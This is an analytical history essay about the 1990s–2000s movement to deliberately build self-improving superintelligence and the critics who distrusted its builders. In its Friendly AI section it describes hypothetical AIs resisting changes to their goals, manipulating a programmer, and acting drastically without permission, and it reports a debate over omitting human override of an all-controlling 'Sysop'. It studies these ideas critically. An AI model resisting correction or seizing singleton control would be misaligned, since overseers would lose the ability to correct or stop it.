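# The case against deliberately building self-improving superintelligence, and the charge that its advocates are overconfident and self-interested

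## Self-improving AI and the movement that set out to build it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Most people who expect one think human engineers will build a machine that is good at designing machines, rather than design a superintelligence directly. That machine would then improve itself or build its own successor, and the process would repeat. In the late 1990s a small movement, organised mostly by e-mail, set out to start that process on purpose, expecting the result to be benevolent. Its critics thought the project dangerous and the people behind it unfit to judge the danger, and they complained that the movement presented guesses as facts. The movement's best-known founder now campaigns against building such a machine at all.

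### The self-improvement loop

The argument in its usual form comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

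The argument is short, and it skips a step. A better designer does not automatically make the next improvement come sooner, because the next improvement may also be harder. Suppose every redesign brings the same proportional gain, the first takes a time T, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the times add up to T/(1 − r). With a first step of two years and every step half as long as the last, the whole series fits inside four years, until some physical limit stops it. If r is exactly 1, ability grows like money at compound interest, which is fast but which people might keep up with. If r is above 1, progress slows down and the explosion never comes. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which takes for granted that r stays low for a good while. The mathematician John von Neumann had been more careful in 1949. In a passage that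 lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reprints, he held that machines below a certain critical complexity can only produce simpler machines, and that above it the process can become explosive. (lukeprog is the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute described below.)

Good gave a reason to think that the first step would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that building a machine only as clever as a person would be a waste of effort, because people can already produce new brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

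Good wanted someone to build an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he thought one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. But he said the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good tend to drop this condition. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote about himself for an award in 1998, when he was over eighty. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines, and he compared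 people to lemmings.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added an argument about speed, which Good had left out. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran those experiments at much higher speed would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. Its work would include making still more intelligent machines, so each round would take less time than the last. This is a reason to think r, in the terms used above, is below 1, but it is only an analogy, and Vinge did not try to measure anything like r.

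Vinge called the event the Singularity, because it is the point at which existing models of human affairs stop being of use. He listed four ways of reaching it:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

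The first three depended largely on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it, and the runaway would never start.

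Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is now called a superintelligence, a word popularized largely by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name. Brundage (2015), a review of the book, describes it as a system vastly above human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which helps to build a better one still. Some writers use the term only for a loop that needs no human in it, and many disagreements about whether RSI has begun result from this difference in definition. The intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in intelligence that RSI might cause, and a very fast one is called a hard takeoff. The Singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence together with the break in human affairs that people expect to follow. Someone can believe in RSI without believing in a hard takeoff,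 which depends on r, and Vinge's other routes could lead to a Singularity that doesn't start with a self-improving program.

### From the Extropians to the Singularitarians

The people who turned these ideas into a programme came largely from the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. In *The Extropian Principles*, Max More (1998), the president of their institute, defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians as those who seek to increase it. Their e-mail list started in 1991, but its public archive begins only in the later 1990s because subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private. By then they were arguing about most of what later writers on the subject would argue about, including Vinge's paper. The economist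 Robin Hanson collected some of their posts on the paper in 1998 as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, described the Extropians mailing list at its best as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also passed on complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a second list, to start on 11 April 1999, for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He meant to approve every member himself, but because the movement had many intelligent people and little money, he would relax the entry standards as far as "letting in any random millionaire" who might be interested.

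The new list's charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, apart from brief mentions, as well as the question "whether a future is desirable in principle". Critics can easily make too much of this, since working groups often refuse to keep reopening the question of their purpose, and Yudkowsky called such questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them back to the Extropians list, where people continued to debate them. But the rule did mean that the people with the plans were now discussing them on a list where nobody was supposed to ask whether the plans were a good idea.

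The word "Singularitarian" changed its meaning at about the same time. An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus had coined it in 1991 for someone who believes that technological progress will cause a singularity in history. Yudkowsky asked him for the word and got it, according to a remark by Yudkowsky preserved on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so believing that a singularity was possible, or even probable, was no longer enough.

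The definition had two other conditions. A Singularitarian had to see the Singularity as a natural event that people cause with technology ("If you do it by chanting a spell, it's magic"), and had to be willing to share whatever fate it brought everyone else. The second condition excluded anyone who hoped to be the first mind copied into a computer and to leave the rest of humanity behind, but not someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things, provided they expected to die too. So the definition did not require a belief that the outcome would be good for people, although Yudkowsky plainly hoped it would be.

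Another mailing list, SL4, opened in February 2000 to discuss transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much strange technology a person can contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list message that a person at level two can think calmly about exploring the galaxy, but that nearly everybody used the scale for what fascinated them instead. Its members preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics, and in April 2001 a correspondent, Arctic Fox (2001), listed the recent ones: an open-source self-improving AI, public reaction to the Singularity, and how to handle the media.

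### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (1999) set out the plan that the movement was to carry out in a long document, *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use its added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes human level. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose those years as deadlines, not as the most likely dates, because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology (building machinery at the scale of molecules) would destroy humanity first.

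There were practical reasons for wanting an institute. Full-time staff would speed up the work, the final program would need expensive computers, and sympathisers needed somewhere to send money, preferably tax-deductible. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for it. In tax filings quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be benevolent towards humans and to stay so. The original plan had relied on open-source volunteers and a whole AI industry to share the labour, but the institute intended from the start to use a private research team. When it became a charity in April 2001, it announced, in a notice that appears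 under Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond the human level.

By then Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence, and over some years the institute shifted from building AI to making it safe. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It now argues that human extinction is the default result of further AI development, and it calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better.

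People from the old lists reached different conclusions. In January 2026 four of them, More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, debated the matter again online. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly pro-AI, Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. More answered that everyone alive is already dying of old age, and that advanced AI might prevent it.

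### Three claims that people run together

Critics of the project make at least three claims about it. They say that it is dangerous, that the people pursuing it are poor judges of the danger, and that the case for it, including the self-improvement loop, is conjecture. Critics may make all three claims together, but the claims need different evidence, and people have held each of them while rejecting another.

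The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he still favoured rushing towards them. He reasoned that a deadly virus or an asteroid will arrive sooner or later, and that a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving it. Vinge had less faith in the builders. He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it, who would believe that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Yet he was confident enough in the Singularity itself to put dates on it. The science journalist John Horgan disagreed. In 2008 he called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and complained that it distracted engineers from real problems. On this view, the project wastes talent, but there is no coming superintelligence to fear.

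Horgan's position shows why critics can't easily combine all their arguments. The fear of a runaway machine depends on the same self-improvement loop as the hope for one, so a critic who dismisses the loop as fantasy gives up the main reason for alarm. Critics can avoid this problem by arguing that the loop is uncertain and that an uncertain catastrophe is still worth worrying about. Good took roughly that view in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that people should already be discussing safeguards.

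The claim about judgment usually comes with a charge of overconfidence and self-interest, which people have made against both the builders and their critics. It is easy to illustrate against the builders. The machine Good expected in the twentieth century did not arrive, and neither did the transhuman seed AI expected by 2010. Yudkowsky's own principles also allowed for self-interest. A Singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood", so long as the godhood was open to everyone.

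Critics of those who warn about superintelligence reply that predicting extinction is at least as bold as predicting utopia, and that warnings also bring donations and attention. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan put Yudkowsky among the smart people who believe things Horgan finds "preposterous". Horgan was expressing disbelief more than making an argument, and his disbelief covers Yudkowsky's hopes as much as his fears. The point about donations is hard to use against MIRI in particular. The institute depended on donations when it promised to build superintelligence and still does now that it wants nobody to build it, so the need for money cannot by itself explain why its message changed.

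## The case for building it on purpose

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued for reaching the Singularity but allowed that a superintelligence might take people apart for spare atoms. He had once been sure that the Powers, the mailing lists' name for mature superintelligences, would be ethical and would therefore keep him alive. He still believed they would be ethical, but he now thought that ethics might not require preserving humanity. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change if the chance that human life has meaning, or that people would survive, were anywhere from 0% to 90%.

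He gave his reasons piecemeal over the next year and a half, mostly in replies to other subscribers. He argued that the world was unstable, so the real choice was between a Singularity and extinction, and that improving human beings would take too long. He also argued that a mature superintelligence would arrive at the same moral truth whatever its makers had put into it.

### Singularity or extinction

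Yudkowsky told a subscriber who wrote as den Otter that the world was "dynamically unstable" and that powerful forces were making it more so. He said this could end only with people dying in a nuclear or nanotechnological war or with a Singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he argued that the Cold War never became open war because nuclear weapons have built-in limits, which nanotechnological weapons would lack. He expected powerful organisations to develop such weapons at full speed and use them at once for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to seize them. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture in detail, which is a serious gap because the case for hurrying depends on this war.

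Yudkowsky also thought that a Singularity was the only lasting alternative to extinction. He argued that if humanity survived another thousand years, somebody would build an AI or re-engineer a brain whatever the safeguards, and that in a million years evolution alone would produce a superintelligence. Since some generation would have to face the choice, he saw no point in leaving it to a later one. This argument gives no reason to rush, and he told Nick Bostrom in a reply that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came in the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because humanity could destroy itself in any year it spent waiting.

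Several subscribers wanted to improve people before anyone built a smarter-than-human machine. One of them, den Otter, proposed raising human intelligence gradually and uploading people, or copying their minds into computers. Yudkowsky answered that one round of neurological enhancement would take at least ten years and would have to start in infancy to work well. He said the first enhanced people would then build an AI anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling one that evolved. He added that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

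In July 1999 Yudkowsky made the same objection using projected dates. He expected nanotechnology in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. Each date assumed that progress continued at its current rate and that none of the other technologies had arrived first. Anyone who wanted all of humanity to upload together would therefore have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop him from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20. He thought nobody could speed up uploading enough to close that gap, because uploading needs far more sophisticated nanotechnology than destroying the world does.

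### The same truth from any starting point

These premises show at most that a superintelligence should come soon, not that it would do anything worthwhile. Yudkowsky relied on an argument about morality to show that it would, and he began that argument by admitting that nobody knows what is right.

Suppose there is a probability p that some things really are better than others, whatever anyone thinks, and a probability 1 − p that nothing matters. If nothing matters, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of an action A is p × V(A), where V(A) is its value if something does matter. Changing p scales the expected value of every action by the same factor and does not change their ranking. A person can therefore act as though objective morality exists without knowing whether it does. Since no human knows what objective morality requires, the sensible first step is to create a mind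 that can find out. Yudkowsky liked the argument because it assumes no values at the start. In January 1999 he offered "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence, as a definition of objective morality.

The sum leaves out the possibility, which many people believe, that things matter to people even if they don't matter to the universe. On that view the second term is not zero, because it is bad for a person if a machine takes them apart. In a March 1999 reply to Yudkowsky, den Otter said that staying alive is always a good decision, and that he would ignore objective morality if it required him to die.

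Yudkowsky had separate grounds for thinking that superintelligences would converge. In February 1999 he argued that an AI needs no goals to begin with. It makes choices by reasoning from what it knows, so its choices change as its intelligence grows. He thought no goal system could stay constant through all that growth, and he expected a superintelligence to pay little attention to the goals it started with. He considered human emotions a poor guide because they are the remains of an older mind that still runs alongside the newer one and influences its opinions. A month later he wrote that he and another subscriber would do nothing irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have "arrived at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". In the same message he conceded that mature superintelligences might be sensitive to their initial conditions, but he worried more that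 the first slightly superhuman mind would run amok.

Bostrom wanted programmers to build strong moral drives into the machine, along with a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. He warned that if a programmer defined "human" too rigidly, people might have to live for billions of years with a machine that forbade them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Errors in the first formulation would either cancel out or grow, he argued, and nobody could predict where a growing error would end. He gave imposed values about a 1% chance of bringing people to paradise who would otherwise have died. He concluded that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers rather than supply them. Bostrom had already objected that a mind can recognise what is good without being moved to do it, and the convergence argument eventually failed on that point.

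Convergence also removed the main reason to wait. Suppose people who hurry have a chance a of reaching the Singularity before a war destroys them, and people who stop to prepare have a smaller chance d. Let q be the chance that a hurried superintelligence spares humanity, and q′ the chance that a carefully prepared one does. Hurrying gives better odds of survival when a × q is greater than d × q′. If every superintelligence converges on the same goals whatever its makers do, q′ equals q, and hurrying gives better odds however small q is. Yudkowsky said something very close to this in October 1999, when he wrote that if people can create benevolent Powers at all, it will be because no force stands in the way, and not because of a heroic effort.

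This explains how Yudkowsky could care so little about the odds. In March 1999 he told den Otter that building an AI Power as fast as possible gave anyone the best chance of getting what they wanted, "almost regardless" of how likely the AI was to be hostile. Without convergence, waiting can be the better choice. For example, if a is 70% and d is 50%, waiting is better if preparation can raise the odds of a good outcome from 30% to more than 42%.

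### How the forecasts fared

Yudkowsky put numbers on the race in a message of 25 March 1999. Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, and probably less, with these dates:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | 2003 | Before 2015 | None by 2015 or since |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 | None by 2020 |
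| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 | None by 2025 |

The 30% chance of survival is hard to score because it had no deadline and humanity's survival would not prove it wrong. The date for the war is easier to score, because 2015 passed without a nanotechnological war or the weapons to fight one, and nobody has built those weapons since. The most realistic date for AI also passed, but AI has since advanced very quickly, while the self-copying molecular machines that Yudkowsky feared still do not exist. He wrongly expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before AI.

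Getting the order wrong weakens the argument more than getting either date wrong. If no war is coming, people who wait are about as likely to reach the Singularity as people who hurry, so d is close to a, and almost any benefit from preparation justifies the delay.

Yudkowsky did hedge his forecasts in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wrote that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, and he gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at the then-current rate of progress, with even odds by 2012. But the nanotechnology he predicted had not arrived by 2020. Reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments had also led him to move the midpoint from 2012 to 2010 or earlier, which made his forecast less accurate.

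The Singularity Institute was just as hopeful about its own work. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reprints the institute's forecast from October 2000. ("Grey goo" is a swarm of self-copying nanomachines that consumes everything.) The institute guessed that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. It also said that an AI built to its proposed design would be friendly to humanity.

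### Designing a Friendly AI

In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out the design behind that answer at near-book length. A couple of months earlier, Yudkowsky had still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, though he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness to a human. He therefore tried to build the kindness in. He planned for bad conditions, as an engineer designs a bridge for far more traffic than anyone expects. He assumed that the AI might become superintelligent in weeks or hours and might control advanced nanotechnology, that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes, and that nobody would get a second try. He also ruled out any safeguard that worked only while the AI was stupid or misinformed, because it would stop working as the AI improved.

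A list of rules would not work under those conditions, since the programmers might write the wrong rules. The AI had to be able to correct its makers' errors and want to do so, but an AI that is certain of its goals does not want to. Suppose such an AI has three goals and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI stops the programmer, even without malice or fear of death, because it judges the change by its current goals, and a future self that pursues all three serves those goals better than one that pursues only two.

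Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, as a map is a guess about a territory. The programmers' statements are then evidence about whether those guesses are right. In his worked example, the AI assigns a 90% probability to an action being Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the action is Friendly and the programmer says so in 72,000, and it is unFriendly and the programmer wrongly approves in 100. If the programmer approves, the probability that the action is Friendly rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer objects, the probability that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. An AI built this way has a reason to welcome correction, because correction makes its guesses more accurate.

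Uncertainty alone is not enough, as Yudkowsky showed in a series of imagined dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI refuses to let anyone revise this goal. The second accepts that it should satisfy the programmer, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The third understands that a programmer's words matter only because a sane programmer usually comes close to what an ideal moral thinker would say. It agrees to change its goal, but it has already transformed the American Midwest. The fourth has learned from earlier mistakes that a ten-second delay does very little harm, so it asks first.

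The third and fourth AIs are trying to learn the process that produces people's moral judgments, so that they can carry it out better than people do. The programmers therefore have no special authority. The AI treats what they say as evidence that is usually reliable, and it should be able to find the right action even when all of them are wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that a programming team's only real decision would be whether to make its AI Friendly, and that every team that chose Friendliness and succeeded would end up with the same AI.

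So the new theory still included convergence, but he thought engineers would have to bring it about, because the AI needs some correct moral content before it can find the rest. In the terms used earlier, q′ could now be higher than q, so careful preparation had some value. But he did not conclude that anyone should slow down. The book's policy chapter marks both regulation and relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology at all, with a minus sign.

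The design's reasoning is circular. The AI believes that the programmers know what Friendliness is because they typed that in, and it believes what they typed because it thinks they know. Yudkowsky acknowledged the circularity and judged it irreducible but not fatal. The only way to test that judgment was to build such an AI, and the institute never did. The evidence for the design consists of invented conversations and probabilities he chose himself. He also quickly replaced parts of it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. In it he joked that the new version should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but a later note in the text records that the insight took two days.

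### What the builders hoped to gain

Yudkowsky once briefly described Friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". His larger hope, which he called Apotheosis, was that every human being could keep growing in mind and character forever. He wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He added that this was possible but could never be promised.

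Yudkowsky suggested that the first superintelligence could turn itself into a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make killing, injuring or altering another person without permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and people could otherwise do as they liked. Most readers will object to giving anything so much power. Yudkowsky replied that people are right to fear absolute power in human hands, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, but that a designed mind need not have that tendency. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the designers succeed in building such a mind.

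*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a more cautious version of the case, which Bostrom made in 2002. He wrote that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but people will have to face them at some point whatever they do. If it comes early, it can help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and a defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument concerns the order of the two technologies, and it can hold even if neither is close. The post itself mocks a cruder argument, which multiplies a one in 10^40 chance of success by 10^52 future lives, prices each life saved at $3,000, and concludes that donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on friendly AI. The joke works against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but Yudkowsky's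 argument in 1999 relied on a large probability of a war, which never happened.

The builders also counted the deaths that would occur while they waited. About 150,000 people die every day, or roughly 55 million a year, and a Friendly superintelligence might save nearly all of them. Bostrom had suggested that postponing the Singularity by a year would be right if the delay greatly improved everyone's chance of survival, and Yudkowsky answered that delay was far more likely to make things worse. In 1999, a year's deaths came to about 0.9% of the world's roughly six billion people. If the Singularity would either kill everyone or save everyone, a year of preparation is therefore worthwhile when it raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point, provided that the year brings no extra risk of war. Counting future generations would lower that threshold.

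For Yudkowsky, though, human survival did not come first. Hughes (1998), another subscriber, quotes him as writing that his allegiance was "to the Singularity first, humanity second". Yudkowsky later held that people might still share the goal of creating a superintelligence even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Hughes disagreed. He put his own survival first, then that of the people he cared about. But he agreed that if no slower path to a friendly Singularity existed, anyone who wanted to live should embrace a fast one. He asked Yudkowsky to explain why a slower path was impossible.

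## The early objection that no one can be trusted to build it

Hughes only wanted a slower path, but other critics on the mailing lists objected to the builders. Whoever builds the first superintelligence decides for everybody, and these critics did not trust anyone to do that. Some of them distrusted Yudkowsky in particular, but their better arguments would apply to any builder, however honest.

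### The egoist's objection

In September 1998, den Otter answered *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* with his own plan. He wrote that only a handful of people understood what was coming and that most of them were transhumanists, which gave transhumanists a head start. He proposed that they get rich by any effective means, set up a research facility and become superintelligent by uploading themselves instead of building an AI. Yudkowsky replied that the Extropians had no money and no power, and asked whether den Otter was sure of being "one of the Chosen". Den Otter answered that he had chosen himself, and that anyone could do the same.

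He accepted that an AI would very likely be easier to make than an enhanced human, but he thought people should ask which was safer. He asked Yudkowsky whether he trusted an AI more than himself. By March 1999 den Otter had made it a rule that any Power "which isn't you" is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict it and everyone else is completely at its mercy, as they would be if God existed. He concluded that a rational person will accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he can transcend and become a Power himself. If that was impossible, den Otter preferred no Singularity at all.

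The critic in this dispute was openly an egoist and gave his motive as "enlightened self-interest", while the advocate, who was in a hurry to build superintelligence, claimed to be acting for everyone. The critic's egoism does not make his objection wrong, since an egoist has as good a reason as anyone to ask what a Power would do to him.

Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that somebody has to go first and asked whom den Otter would trust, and den Otter said no one. Lorrey had suggested giving the candidates lie-detector tests and having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people, and that the rich and powerful would never agree to it. He also thought an honest candidate could still be dangerous, because even the kindest person alive might turn into a genocidal Power. This is a better argument than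 the egoism around it because it doesn't require anyone to have a bad character.

His remedy was a club whose members would watch one another and all upload at the same moment, after which "all bets are off". Yudkowsky thought that a rule under which only one person can win would produce a "snake-pit" in which everyone had a reason to sabotage everyone else. The worry had some basis, since den Otter later remarked, with a winking smiley, that it would not be hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky answered that shooting him would delay AI by a few years and would also remove someone working on human intelligence enhancement.

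In the same message Yudkowsky argued that an egoist should prefer AI anyway. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at 1%, which he called extremely optimistic, and the chance of a benevolent AI at 10%, which he called extremely pessimistic. Den Otter replied that the odds depended partly on what researchers chose to work on, and that if some of the leading AI researchers switched to enhancing humans, that could easily become the more likely route. By March 2000 Yudkowsky had changed his figures to 30% for AI and 0.1% for uploading, and den Otter asked where they came from. In a reply that den Otter quotes, Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". The 0.1% followed from symmetry, since if a thousand people upload and only one survives the struggle, each has one chance in a thousand.

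The symmetry argument doesn't need the invented figure. Let b be the chance that an AI Power treats people well, and u the chance that a club of n members manages to upload before a war or an AI stops it. If the members then fight until one is left, each has a u/n chance of being the survivor, so AI gives each member better odds whenever b is greater than u/n. With a thousand members, b only has to exceed 0.1%, even if the club is certain to upload. Den Otter expected the new Powers to compromise, which would avoid this result, but that meant trusting 999 other Powers, which his own rule forbids.

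Yudkowsky argued further that the thousand would need a peace treaty and a Sysop, the all-controlling AI he was already proposing, to enforce it. Den Otter conceded this "in a way", for the time being. His rule really means that nobody may become a Power. Whether that is sensible depends on how dangerous it is to wait, and on that question his judgment has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In August 1999 den Otter argued that fifty years without a nuclear war was a good precedent, and that most people would survive even a full-scale one, whereas a hostile AI would kill everybody.

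Egoism aside, den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than its programmers, because it starts out as a human creation, no doubt a flawed one. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had said that even for purely selfish reasons he would rather trust an AI than himself, because human minds are messy and did not evolve to survive changes to their architecture. Den Otter also asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but he believed the social anxiety caused by planning one would outweigh the danger of not having it. He said the programmers would have to get it right the first time, by which he meant building something that tolerates flaws. Den Otter suggested several independent Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, like the redundant computers in an airliner. That would protect against a fault in one machine, but not against a mistake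 shared by all the designs.

Yudkowsky did not trust everyone either. In March 1999 he wrote of a "No-Upload list" and said den Otter and a subscriber called Bryan Moss worried him. He left himself off the list because he had promised to do nothing irrevocable too early, though other people had no assurance of this beyond his word.

### Leitl's objection to any human builder

Eugen Leitl, another Extropian, trusted no one to build superintelligence, himself included. In June 2002 he argued that experiments with self-improving loops could be lethal and that people should slow down the most dangerous ones. He said he liked AI "just fine", but not a superhuman AI in a runaway loop while people watched from outside. Yudkowsky quotes his prediction that a very small group would write what it took to be the consensus of the day into a seed AI, then enforce it through "a despot proxy".

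Yudkowsky called this a gross misrepresentation. He wrote that when all of humanity's future is at stake, any personal influence is undue influence, and that Friendly AI was meant to address how a team could avoid exerting it. Leitl thought it took some nerve to say so, since building a seed AI successfully would already be a large and irreversible influence. He didn't trust anybody's judgment on this. "Nor do I, of course," Yudkowsky answered, and that was why the AI had to be more than a proxy for its programmers. The next day Leitl said that Yudkowsky had missed the point. He did not trust Yudkowsky, or anyone else "who goes on two legs", to build a runaway seed AI, whether or not it was Friendly.

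Yudkowsky's reply relied on the design described earlier, in which the AI learns how its programmers reach moral judgments but gives the programmers no special authority. It would keep only the parts of that process that were not peculiar to them. Yudkowsky wrote that if Leitl was the saner of the two, a Friendly AI would have no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's views, even if he had built it.

This is a serious answer to the charge that the builders would impose their own values, but it does not answer Leitl's question about who gets to switch the machine on. Somebody has to judge beforehand that the design works, and under the institute's plan the builders alone would do it. The AI's own verdict can't settle the matter, because an AI that had learned the wrong process would find its conclusions just as convincing. Yet Yudkowsky's replies to Leitl assumed that the AI would be Friendly. When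 Leitl said that he trusted nobody with the problem, Yudkowsky told him to "turn the problem over to a Friendly AI". He also predicted that a Friendly AI would be persuaded by the argument of whichever of them was thinking clearly.

A hypothetical example illustrates how far the builders' approval could be trusted. Suppose that 20 of every 100 designs are sound, and that the builders approve 95% of the sound ones but miss the fatal flaw in 20% of the others. They approve 19 sound designs and 16 unsound ones, so a design they approve has a 54% chance of being sound. If a second team is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, a design that both approve has an 85% chance. If the second team has the same blind spots, its approval adds nothing. These figures depend on the builders' ability to find flaws, not their sincerity, and nobody outside the team can measure how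 many flaws it misses. Yudkowsky was more hopeful about the share of designs that would be sound. He denied that anyone smart enough to build a seed AI would get it wrong by default, but the only evidence he gave Leitl was the amount of computing power then available.

Leitl said he objected mainly to how the AI would enforce its rules, whatever they were. He considered absolute control evil in itself. Agreements between people can adapt, and none of the parties is omnipotent. Society would stagnate if the AI's rules were fixed. An AI that kept asking people for new rules would be open to pressure and drift, and Leitl did not want it interrupting his life to make him vote.

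Yudkowsky thought it made no moral difference whether one mind enforced a rule or many did. He had already pointed out that a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could still be wrong. He asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw little difference between a gun that cannot be fired at someone and a law that threatens the gunman with life in prison, except that the gun works better and frightens people less. His other example was slavery, which society outlaws but does not fully prevent, and which a Sysop could make impossible. He did object to changing people's thoughts, which he called "entirely evil".

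That example also weakens his argument, because the law protected slave owners for much of history, and perfect enforcement would have caught every runaway and everyone who hid one. When enforcement is imperfect, people can act on a better moral view before the authorities share it. Yudkowsky would answer that his AI was supposed to learn how moral views improve, not the views of one period. But this works only if the design succeeds, and the builders would again decide whether it had.

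*Sysops and enlightened despots*, a message from August 2001, also raised a practical problem. Some dangers may be impossible to recognize with any finite amount of computing. A Sysop would then have to either confine everyone to a limited space or let some dangers through, and it might set one off itself while searching. Confined people would also be easier to wipe out all at once.

Yudkowsky came to regret mentioning the Sysop. He told Leitl that it was a separate speculation, and that a Friendly AI might be no more powerful than the other minds around it and need not be a singleton, a single power that nobody can oppose. But he also said that a team must build an AI that could act as a singleton if necessary. The AI would therefore be able to act as the despot Leitl feared, even if nobody had decided that it should.

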